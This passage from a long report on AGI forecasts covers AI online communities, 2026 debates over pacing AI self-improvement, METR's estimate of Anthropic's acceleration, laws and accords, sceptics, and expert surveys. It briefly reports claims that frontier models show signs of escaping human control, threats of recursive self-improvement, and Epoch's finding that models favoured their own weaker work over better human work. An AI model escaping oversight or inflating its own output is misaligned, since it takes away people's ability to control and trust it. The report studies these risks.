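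The disappointment was partly due to timing, because OpenAI had released several improved models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and users compared the new one with a system a few months old. GPT-5 was a large improvement on GPT-4, and the length of software task it could complete was roughly in line with the earlier trend. Still, people who had expected a sudden jump had reason to reconsider. *AI 2027* had already moved its median for superhuman programmers back by about a year and a half in July. In October Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said that AGI was about a decade away. The press reported this as a sceptical view, although the same forecast would have seemed enthusiastic ten years earlier.

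### The online camps

In 1995 about 500 people followed the Extropian mailing list. Thirty years later the Reddit forum r/singularity had more than three million members, though that figure overstates its following because it includes everyone who joined and never left. Members share news of each model and argue about whether AGI has arrived, whether they will lose their jobs, and whether governments will then pay everyone an income. Many hope that AI will cure ageing, as the Extropians did. The forum has no creed, and newcomers brought a good deal of doubt after ChatGPT's release. Sceptics can post freely, though other members may downvote their comments until few people see them.

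Some of the older enthusiasts disliked this and moved to a much smaller board, r/accelerate. It describes itself as an alternative to forums overrun by "decelerationists" and "luddites", and its moderators ban people who oppose AI. In 2025 they told the news site 404 Media that they had also removed more than a hundred users who thought a chatbot had revealed a cosmic truth to them or made them into gods. The moderators had the same worry as Yudkowsky when he wrote his rules for Singularitarians. But by excluding critics too, they lost the people most likely to notice when ordinary members were getting carried away.

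Effective accelerationism, usually written "e/acc", began on Twitter in 2022, and its name parodies effective altruism. It has no formal membership, but supporters put the abbreviation after their names. *Forbes* revealed in December 2023 that its leading account, Beff Jezos, belonged to Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Verdon argued from thermodynamics that matter tends towards arrangements that capture and use more energy, that life and markets are examples, and that people should help this process by building AI as fast as possible. Even if the physics is right, it doesn't follow that the result would be good for anyone, since a planet covered in machines, with no people on it, might also use energy very efficiently.

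The investor Marc Andreessen gave a more familiar reason in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. He argued that AI will save lives, so slowing it down causes deaths, and he called such deaths "a form of murder". Yudkowsky once argued for haste in much the same way, but later concluded that a badly designed superintelligence would kill everyone. Accelerationists mostly reply that this outcome is unlikely. They call people who expect it "doomers" or "decels", and Andreessen's manifesto lists "existential risk" among the ideas he regards as enemies. Verdon has nevertheless debated his opponents in public for hours at a time.

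Campaigners for a pause often expect AGI as soon as accelerationists do. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023 to demand an international treaty that would stop the training of the most powerful general systems until developers know how to make them safe. Supporters need not agree on the danger, and some worry more about jobs or concentrated power than about extinction, but PauseAI allows only lawful protest. People who wanted to go further formed StopAI, which demands a permanent ban on AGI and has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. In September 2025 one of StopAI's founders went on hunger strike outside Anthropic.

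These groups are much smaller than r/singularity. PauseAI's demonstration outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025, one of its largest, drew about 60 people. The protesters accused the company of breaking a promise by releasing a model before publishing details of its safety tests. Two months later, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by PauseAI making the same complaint.

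## 2026: Companies, lawmakers and sceptics respond

A year after the hunger strike outside Anthropic, the company's chief executive called on the AI industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thought AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer of 2026 and that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably within days.

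In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July, more than 1,100 people at AI companies had already asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. People could sign without having a date for AGI in mind or even wanting a slowdown yet. But the request makes little sense unless AI might soon do much of the work of AI research. The letter is therefore better evidence of its signatories' expectations than the Puerto Rico letter of 2015, which people could sign because they were worried about self-driving cars.

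### How much Anthropic has sped up

The best outside evidence of a speed-up comes from METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR took no payment for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

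METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It based this on an index combining many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of doing the analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

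METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) stresses that METR had no decisive evidence for this, and METR thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

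Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took the estimate to mean that events were several months ahead of *AI 2027*. In that scenario, algorithms improve three times as fast as normal in January 2027, which makes overall progress about twice as fast. METR estimated the same overall rate for October 2026. But the bottom of METR's range would put Anthropic at about early 2026 in the scenario, and the top at about spring 2027. Mowshowitz also wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and that METR had seen no strong diminishing returns. That last observation mildly supports the view that *r* is above 1, though returns could still diminish later.

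Anthropic's own figure, eight times as much code per engineer, is harder to interpret. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR but was giving his own opinion, tried to infer from it how much faster the research was going. If engineers used to spend half their time writing code, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to build, even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold rise means one of these assumptions is wrong. One participant in the discussion suggested that people now test far more product ideas in code but find good ones about as often as before. In that case, most of the extra code adds little to progress. Kwa noted that some of his colleagues disagreed with his model.

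On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The statement appeared in an amended S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public. Under the policy, a speed-up counts whether the company observes it or expects it. Anthropic wrote that it was relying on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models", so the statement is largely a forecast. The forecast carries some weight because Anthropic could face legal claims if it misled investors, but investors may also be pleased to hear that a company's products will soon improve faster.

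METR has generally been less reassuring than Anthropic about this threshold. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

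Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Anthropic calls the policy a voluntary framework (2026). In February the company rewrote it and dropped a pledge to pause if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research. Semafor reported that an executive saw no sense in making such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, provides for risk reports and outside reviews of them.

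### A speed limit for self-improvement

If no company will slow down alone, the remaining option is a law that binds them all. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined such a law for the United States. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing, and let evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. The government could block a risky training run. After building a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

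The waiting period is meant to slow the feedback loop. However fast its machines worked, a company could complete only about four rounds of improvement a year with a 90-day wait, or six with a 60-day wait. The rule would not limit how much a company could improve its models in each round. A company might also try to avoid the wait by building a series of models that were each only slightly stronger than the last, so the rule's effect would depend heavily on how the law defined "much stronger".

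Amodei rejected a pause. He thought that it was infeasible, that authoritarian states must not get AI first, that the benefits were too great, and that companies could build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His point about authoritarian states repeats Vinge's argument about competition, but it leads him to propose that everyone go somewhat slower, including through talks with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The missing argument matters because a delay of 90 days helps only if researchers can use the time to solve the problem.

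Other critics objected to who was making the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race, preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a $30 trillion market. He did not think the industry should police itself. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had dismissed "doomer narratives" after GPT-5, called the November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Even a sincere company could benefit in this way, because large firms can afford auditors that a newcomer cannot. But a compulsory wait after each much stronger model would most hurt the companies that build the strongest models. Amodei could also be right about the speed-up even if Anthropic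 gained the most from the law.

### Two dates from Google DeepMind

Two of DeepMind's founders gave dates that autumn. *'It's Soon'* (2026), in The Free Press Journal, reported in October that Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer". By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. On 25 November Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than half, provisionally 65%, according to Digg (2026). By minimal AGI he means a system that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can.

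The two men were forecasting different events. Almost nobody could pass Hassabis's test, whereas Legg's threshold is closer to the level of the median adult in the scheme that he, Burnell and colleagues proposed. Legg could therefore be right in 2027 and Hassabis wrong in 2029 even if they agreed about how AI would progress. Legg's forecast can be checked within thirteen months of his making it, though people will have to agree on whether a particular system qualifies. Both men help run a company that sells AI, and surveyed experts with no such stake give a much wider range of dates.

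### Laws, promises and bills

Governments have passed few laws that depend on a view about AGI. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closest in the United States. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model escapes their control. The White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws. In July, the framework's entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), listed it as not yet enacted.

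President Trump's executive order of 2 June is in force. It gives priority to AI-assisted cyber defence and sets up classified tests of AI models, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The order comes with a voluntary framework for government review of the most advanced models. The framework was still confidential in September, when a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)).

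On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and send all the reports to a board committee. The accord has no legal force. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Trump called it morally binding and that Vice President Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

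The accord's name is a poor guide to what the signatories expect. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reported that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. On its website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the government declares that the country is in a race for super intelligence and offers "SI literacy" to schoolchildren. An American official who uses the term may now mean an ordinary chatbot. Bostrom had preferred "superintelligence" in 2014 because "singularity" had picked up too many meanings, but "superintelligence" now has too many as well.

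Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar use the word "superintelligence" in its older sense. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the list of traits would cover existing products. Any version of the bill faces this problem, because a ban has to name something inspectors can recognise before a superintelligence exists. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Casar has said a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement would then be a priority.

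The bill shows that the idea now has sponsors on the American left. As recently as February, Kagan-Kans (2026) had argued in *The left is missing out on AI* that the left as a movement treated AI as something to hate, mock and ignore. In early December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency", though neither his speech nor the bill changes any company's legal obligations.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and AI was more prominent than in any earlier campaign. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, found that candidates of both parties talked about job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Voters can care about all three without expecting AGI. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot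 measures. Campaign groups that wanted safety rules did well, while those funded by the AI industry did poorly. The article judged strong legislation much more likely than before, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

Officials in China have also begun to use the language of the older movement. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay has no legal force, but that month China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI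 legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of a system. The two governments have also arranged a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

In 2025 Vance doubted that America could pause because China might not. The essay is some evidence that Chinese officials fear the same outcome, but much weaker evidence that they would stop, since American officials and executives have expressed such fears for years while the companies carried on.

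### What the sceptics now dispute

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", have founded a non-profit with Rishi Bommasani called the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) sort opinions by whether people take seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks that slow its effects. Executives who expect a century of progress within a few years take the power seriously but not the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously.

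They treat AI that automates AI research as a serious prospect, and the new lab will gather evidence about it. But they don't assume that it would lead to superintelligence, and they expect society to change only as fast as people and organisations can. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's achievements on tasks with verifiable answers and its achievements on open-ended work. They want many defences against AI's risks and consider the resilience of society the most neglected.

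This fits their earlier argument and need not be a retreat after a year of fast progress. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had already warned readers who came round to their view because GPT-5 disappointed them that they might have misunderstood it. Their thesis was about how slowly institutions absorb an invention, even if AI keeps improving, so the quality of a new model can't by itself confirm or refute it. The thesis would be in doubt if cautious institutions such as hospitals and courts reorganised themselves around AI within a few years.

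Dan Williams writes that responsible sceptics don't call current systems fancy autocomplete, deny that they can do things they plainly can, or confidently announce that progress is about to hit a wall. They can still argue, in part, that the largest and fastest transformation in human history should start with a low probability of happening in the next few years, because events that strange are rare.

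The strength of that point depends on the evidence. Suppose someone starts with a 1% probability and sees evidence that is ten times as likely if the transformation is coming as if it is not. The odds rise from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9%. This person should still bet against the transformation, but would be foolish to ignore it. Williams similarly knows of no conclusive argument for scepticism, so he thinks sceptics must allow that the believers could be right, and that society should plan for that possibility.

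Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments do not challenge the direction of the forecasts, but some critics, such as Cal Newport, do dispute it. Even people who agree on the direction can disagree widely about policy. Someone who expects AI to take over most AI research by 2028 needs a law this year, while someone who expects it by 2080 can leave the matter to a later generation.

### The Riemann hypothesis and ordinary office work

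Mathematical results from 2026 are the most striking evidence for Williams's view. In September Quanta reported that an AI system had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carried a million-dollar reward. Software checked the proof. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Others have independently verified that proof, and Williams thinks it might be the most important advance in mathematics in a century.

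These results make it hard to maintain that such systems can only rearrange what people have already written. An expert worked with Claude on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof doesn't establish what Claude could have done alone, but experts working without such a machine had failed for decades. The proof is much weaker evidence about how fast society will change. Many theorems that mathematicians had proved by assuming the hypothesis are now secure, but hospitals and factories will go on working as before.

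Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI. A computer can check each step of a formal proof, so a system can try a vast number of approaches and keep the one that works. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, most of which a computer cannot check in this way. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two versions of Claude analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

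This is close to what Kapoor and colleagues would predict. It also raises a doubt about the estimate for Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks, but when Epoch's staff graded the real tasks by hand, Astra averaged 65% and Fable 82%. An index that doesn't reflect this 17-point gap may also be a poor measure of how quickly models are improving at research, and METR relied on Anthropic's version of that index.

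AI research includes both kinds of work. An engineer can measure whether a program runs faster or a model's prediction error has fallen, so an AI system can try thousands of ideas on such problems, as it can with a proof. Choosing which experiments should get scarce computing power, or noticing that an odd result matters, is more like Epoch's tasks. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff still chose most of the problems. If AI systems stay poor at such choices, Amdahl's law limits how much they can speed up research, however good they become at the rest.

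Epoch's test covered one month and used a strict standard. An employer can make good use of work that is 82% complete if somebody competent finishes it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that models were completing longer tasks and getting better at tasks that are hard to score. That could mean that open-ended work is only a year or two behind mathematics. Kapoor and colleagues expect the gap to matter for longer. Repeating Epoch's tasks on each new generation of models would be a fairly cheap way to find out.

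## What AI researchers, forecasters and economists say in surveys

Most AI researchers have never told a journalist when they expect AGI, so surveys are the main way to find out what they think. People have been conducting these surveys for more than a decade, and their central estimates for AGI range from the early 2030s to the twenty-second century. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but much of it comes from how the organisers worded the question and who answered, so a date is hard to interpret without those details.

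### From 2012 to 2022

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to 549 people, and 170 replied. They asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Their paper *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the median answers as 2022, 2040 and 2075.

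About two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences on AGI or the philosophy of AI and were therefore already interested in the question. Müller and Bostrom also wrote to a hundred of the most cited AI researchers. Only 29 answered, and their median year for an even chance was 2050.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, objected to this sample. In 2016 he polled the fellows of the AAAI, the society whose 2009 panel had been doubtful about an intelligence explosion. He asked when they thought people would achieve superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it. Of 193 fellows, 80 replied. None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni published the results as *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity*.

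The title of Etzioni's article doesn't follow from his poll. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that he had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. A person can expect it in forty years and still worry about it. The option "more than 25 years" would also cover both a fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 and one who expected it in 2500. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given roughly human-level machines a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, so many of them could have chosen the same option, and the two polls hardly conflict.

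AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, tried to avoid relying on interested volunteers by writing to everyone who had recently published at the leading machine-learning conferences. It asked when they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which machines outdo human workers at every task. In 2016, 352 researchers took part, and their combined forecast gave an even chance of HLMI by 2061. In 2022, after GPT-3 had come out, 738 took part, and the date moved one year earlier, to 2060.

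### The survey of 2,778 authors

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT. The forecast date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved to 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous survey. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) as the largest survey of AI researchers they know of.

The group collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at six leading venues and found working email addresses for 18,459 of them. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a trial showed that paying people was worthwhile, so the group offered everyone $50. Of those contacted, 2,778 (15%) replied. Each person saw only some of the questions, so the 2047 figure comes from 1,714 respondents. The group told them to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone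 adopted it, and to assume that nothing seriously disrupted science.

Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's points and then averaged the curves. The average reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The 2047 figure is an average of probabilities, so it doesn't mean that half of researchers expected HLMI by then. If half were certain it would come in 2030 and the other half were certain of 2100, the average would stay at 50% for seventy years, although no respondent put the chance at 50%. The real answers were less extreme, but ranged from a few years to centuries.

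Another 774 people answered a question about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the 50% dates for tasks and occupations should be close together, but they were more than sixty years apart, as they were in 2016 and 2022.

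Grace and colleagues don't know why the two dates differ. One possible reason is that the people asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had then tried to think of one of the last jobs machines would take over. Picturing a difficult case may have led them to give a later date. Members of the same profession gave both dates, 2047 and 2116, in the same month, so quoting only one leaves out half the result.

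The forecasts for AI research, the job that matters most for recursive self-improvement, are similarly odd. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that the median respondent gave AI a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033. The combined forecast for HLMI was about 25% by the early 2030s. The first figure is a median and the second comes from an average, so they aren't strictly comparable, but it is hard to see how machines could do every task and still be unable to do that job.

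AI Impacts also showed about 300 people a version of Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and development and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. Of these, 29% thought the argument was likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about an even chance, and 47% thought it unlikely. A different group estimated how soon after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) there would be machines vastly better than people at every profession. The median answer was a 10% chance within two years and 60% within thirty.

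These answers fit Dan Williams's distinction between direction and speed. In 2023 the typical researcher thought human-level machines would probably lead to superintelligence eventually, but not quickly. In that sense the direction was already mainstream among specialists, while the singularitarian timetable was a minority view, held by almost three in ten.

The median respondent gave a 5% chance that HLMI would turn out extremely badly, such as by causing human extinction. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. About 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% said faster progress would, and the rest preferred the current speed.

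Opinion may have shifted since. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. A researcher could support such a policy without expecting AGI by any particular year.

### The AAAI's question about scaling

In March 2025 the AAAI published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The Tech Policy Press article *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* relied on this result.

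The AAAI did not ask when AGI would arrive, so its survey doesn't show how many of the 76%, or of the minority, expect it soon. A researcher who thinks that scaling will fail but that somebody will invent a better kind of memory and build AGI by 2031 would be among the 76%. One who thinks that scaling will work but that nobody will be able to afford enough chips until 2065 would be in the minority.

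"Current approaches" is also vague. By early 2025 companies were already training models to reason at length before answering, and a respondent could regard that as part of the current approach or as a departure from it. Still, most respondents did not accept the scaling hypothesis in its simple form. This is evidence against the claim that researchers agree on the route to AGI. It is evidence against a near date only if new methods will take a long time to find, and the AAAI didn't ask about that.

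### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to question the same people repeatedly. When one-off surveys give different results, it is hard to tell whether people changed their minds or different people replied. According to the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, the panel began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. It also includes 60 superforecasters, who made unusually accurate predictions in past tournaments, and a sample of the public.

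The institute asked the panel about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). To count as AGI, a system must be on sale, cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful desk work in every mainly non-physical occupation. A footnote to the post instead defines AGI as a system that beats the best human performance on the vast majority of such work, so a system might meet one definition years before the other.

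Panellists estimated the probability that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they would expect this if it happens. The median expert gave a probability of 80%. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

It would be easy to read this as an even chance of AGI by 2050, but the dates apply only to the 80% of cases in which AGI arrives this century. The overall chance for each year comes from multiplying the two numbers:

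- by 2039, 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20, or about 20%
- by 2050, 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40, or about 40%
- by 2065, 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, or about 60%

The overall chance therefore reaches 50% at some point between 2050 and 2065, probably around 2057.

These calculations are approximate because they multiply two medians that may come from different people. Suppose three experts put the probability of AGI this century at 100%, 80% and 50%, and the probability of it arriving by 2039, if it arrives at all, at 10%, 25% and 50% in some order. Multiplying the medians, 80% and 25%, gives 20%. If the experts' 2039 figures are 10%, 50% and 25% respectively, their overall probabilities are 10%, 40% and 12.5%, with a median of 12.5%. If the 2039 figures are instead 25%, 50% and 10%, the overall probabilities are 25%, 40% and 5%, with a median of 25%. This method can show that the typical expert's figure for 2039 is far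 below 50%, but it can't distinguish 15% from 25%.

Near-term AGI would have to arrive by the spring of 2036, so the panel's figure for it must be somewhat below 20%. These experts therefore do not expect near-term AGI, but they would have given a much lower figure if they considered the idea absurd.

In mid-2025 and again in 2026, the institute asked the panel how important AI would be by 2040, using a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among panellists who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, though most individuals changed their answers very little. The survey closed before AI systems proved two of the Millennium Prize problems and before METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, so the panel might well give earlier dates today.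 In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that most forecasters, especially superforecasters, had expected slower progress than occurred.

### Who gives the earliest dates

Smaller and more specialised groups have given much earlier dates than the panel or the conference authors.

| Who answered | When | What has to exist | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
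| Authors at leading AI conferences | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| Other authors in the same survey | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | 2116 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than most professionals at nearly all desk work | about 2057 |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI able to take over more than 90% of jobs | 2033 |
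| US national security practitioners | April–July 2026 | AGI | 2032 |
| Users of Metaculus | 2025 | AGI | 2031 |

The 59 AI safety leaders were attending a summit on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). Half of them gave a date between 2031 and 2036 for a 50% chance of AGI, and nobody gave one later than 2045. Their definition of AGI covered more than 90% of jobs, which must include a good deal of physical work that LEAP left out, so an easier definition doesn't obviously explain the gap with LEAP. Several of the safety leaders said they would have given earlier dates for office work alone.

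The better explanation is who chooses to attend such a summit. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to build a career on preventing it from killing everyone, and the survey's organisers acknowledged that their sample was self-selected. The respondents may still be right, and they have thought about the question far more than most conference authors have. But if most people who entered the field already believed AGI was near, their agreement is weak evidence that it is.

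The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports the answers of 111 security practitioners, most with experience in places such as the Defense Department, the State Department and the White House. Their median best guess for AGI was 2032, and the median respondent was 90% confident that it would arrive by 2040. Few people would call these officials singularitarians, but 93% of them had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and the Future of Life Institute supported the project. Because most of them have to rely on others for their views about the technology, the survey is better evidence that part of the American security establishment now assumes near-term AGI as a matter of course than that AGI is near.

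Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast future events and build up a record of accuracy. It combines the forecasts and updates the result as people change their minds, so it responds to news much faster than a survey does. Grace and colleagues report that the site's median forecast for AGI was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. Users choose which questions to answer, so those who forecast AGI tend to be people who find it interesting. Many also come from the rationalist and effective altruist communities.

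### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, reports a survey that asked economists separately about AI's progress and its effects. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public responded between October 2025 and February 2026.

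Respondents estimated the chance that 2030 would most closely resemble each of three scenarios. In the moderate one, AI runs research laboratories with some supervision and finishes coding tasks that would take a person five days. In the rapid one, AI outperforms every software engineer and runs businesses as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and industrial work faster than people. Economists gave the moderate scenario 47% on average and the rapid one 14%. Their total of 61% was nearly the same as the AI experts' 62%, which suggests that economists were not especially sceptical about what AI would be able to do.

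They nevertheless expected the economy to carry on much as before, with a median growth forecast of 2.5% a year. Typical official and private forecasts were 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Even when economists assumed the rapid scenario, their median forecast was only 3.5% by 2050, with a likely range of 1% to 7%. They did expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62.6% to 55%, with AI causing about half of the fall.

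An economy growing at 3.5% a year doubles in about twenty years, and one growing at 7% doubles in about ten. Ajeya Cotra's "transformative" AI would double it every two and a half years. The economists were imagining machines that could run companies and factories, but even the top of their likely range was far below the growth that singularitarians expect from such machines. They disagree more with the third of Williams's claims, that society will change very soon after superintelligence arrives, than with the first two.

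According to a passage from the paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), differences between scenarios for AI progress accounted for just 5.2% of the variance in the growth forecasts. The rest was within scenarios, so nearly all of the variance would remain even if everyone knew how capable AI would be in 2030.

The economists expected modest growth because earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to raise productivity, power plants and data centres take years to build, and populations are ageing. Some also pointed out that no developed economy has sustained growth above 10%. These are good reasons if AI is a better tool for human workers. They are less convincing if the rapid scenario is taken literally, because a shortage of workers has limited every past economy, and robots that could do nearly all factory work could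 build more robots. Some economists may have expected energy and raw materials to become the new limits. Others may not have believed the scenario they were told to assume.

### What interest rates imply

Economists can also look for investors' beliefs in market prices. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that if investors expected AGI soon, long-term interest rates would be much higher. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be far richer in twenty years, or dead by then. With fewer savers, borrowers have to offer higher rates. Halperin later worked on the economists' survey too.

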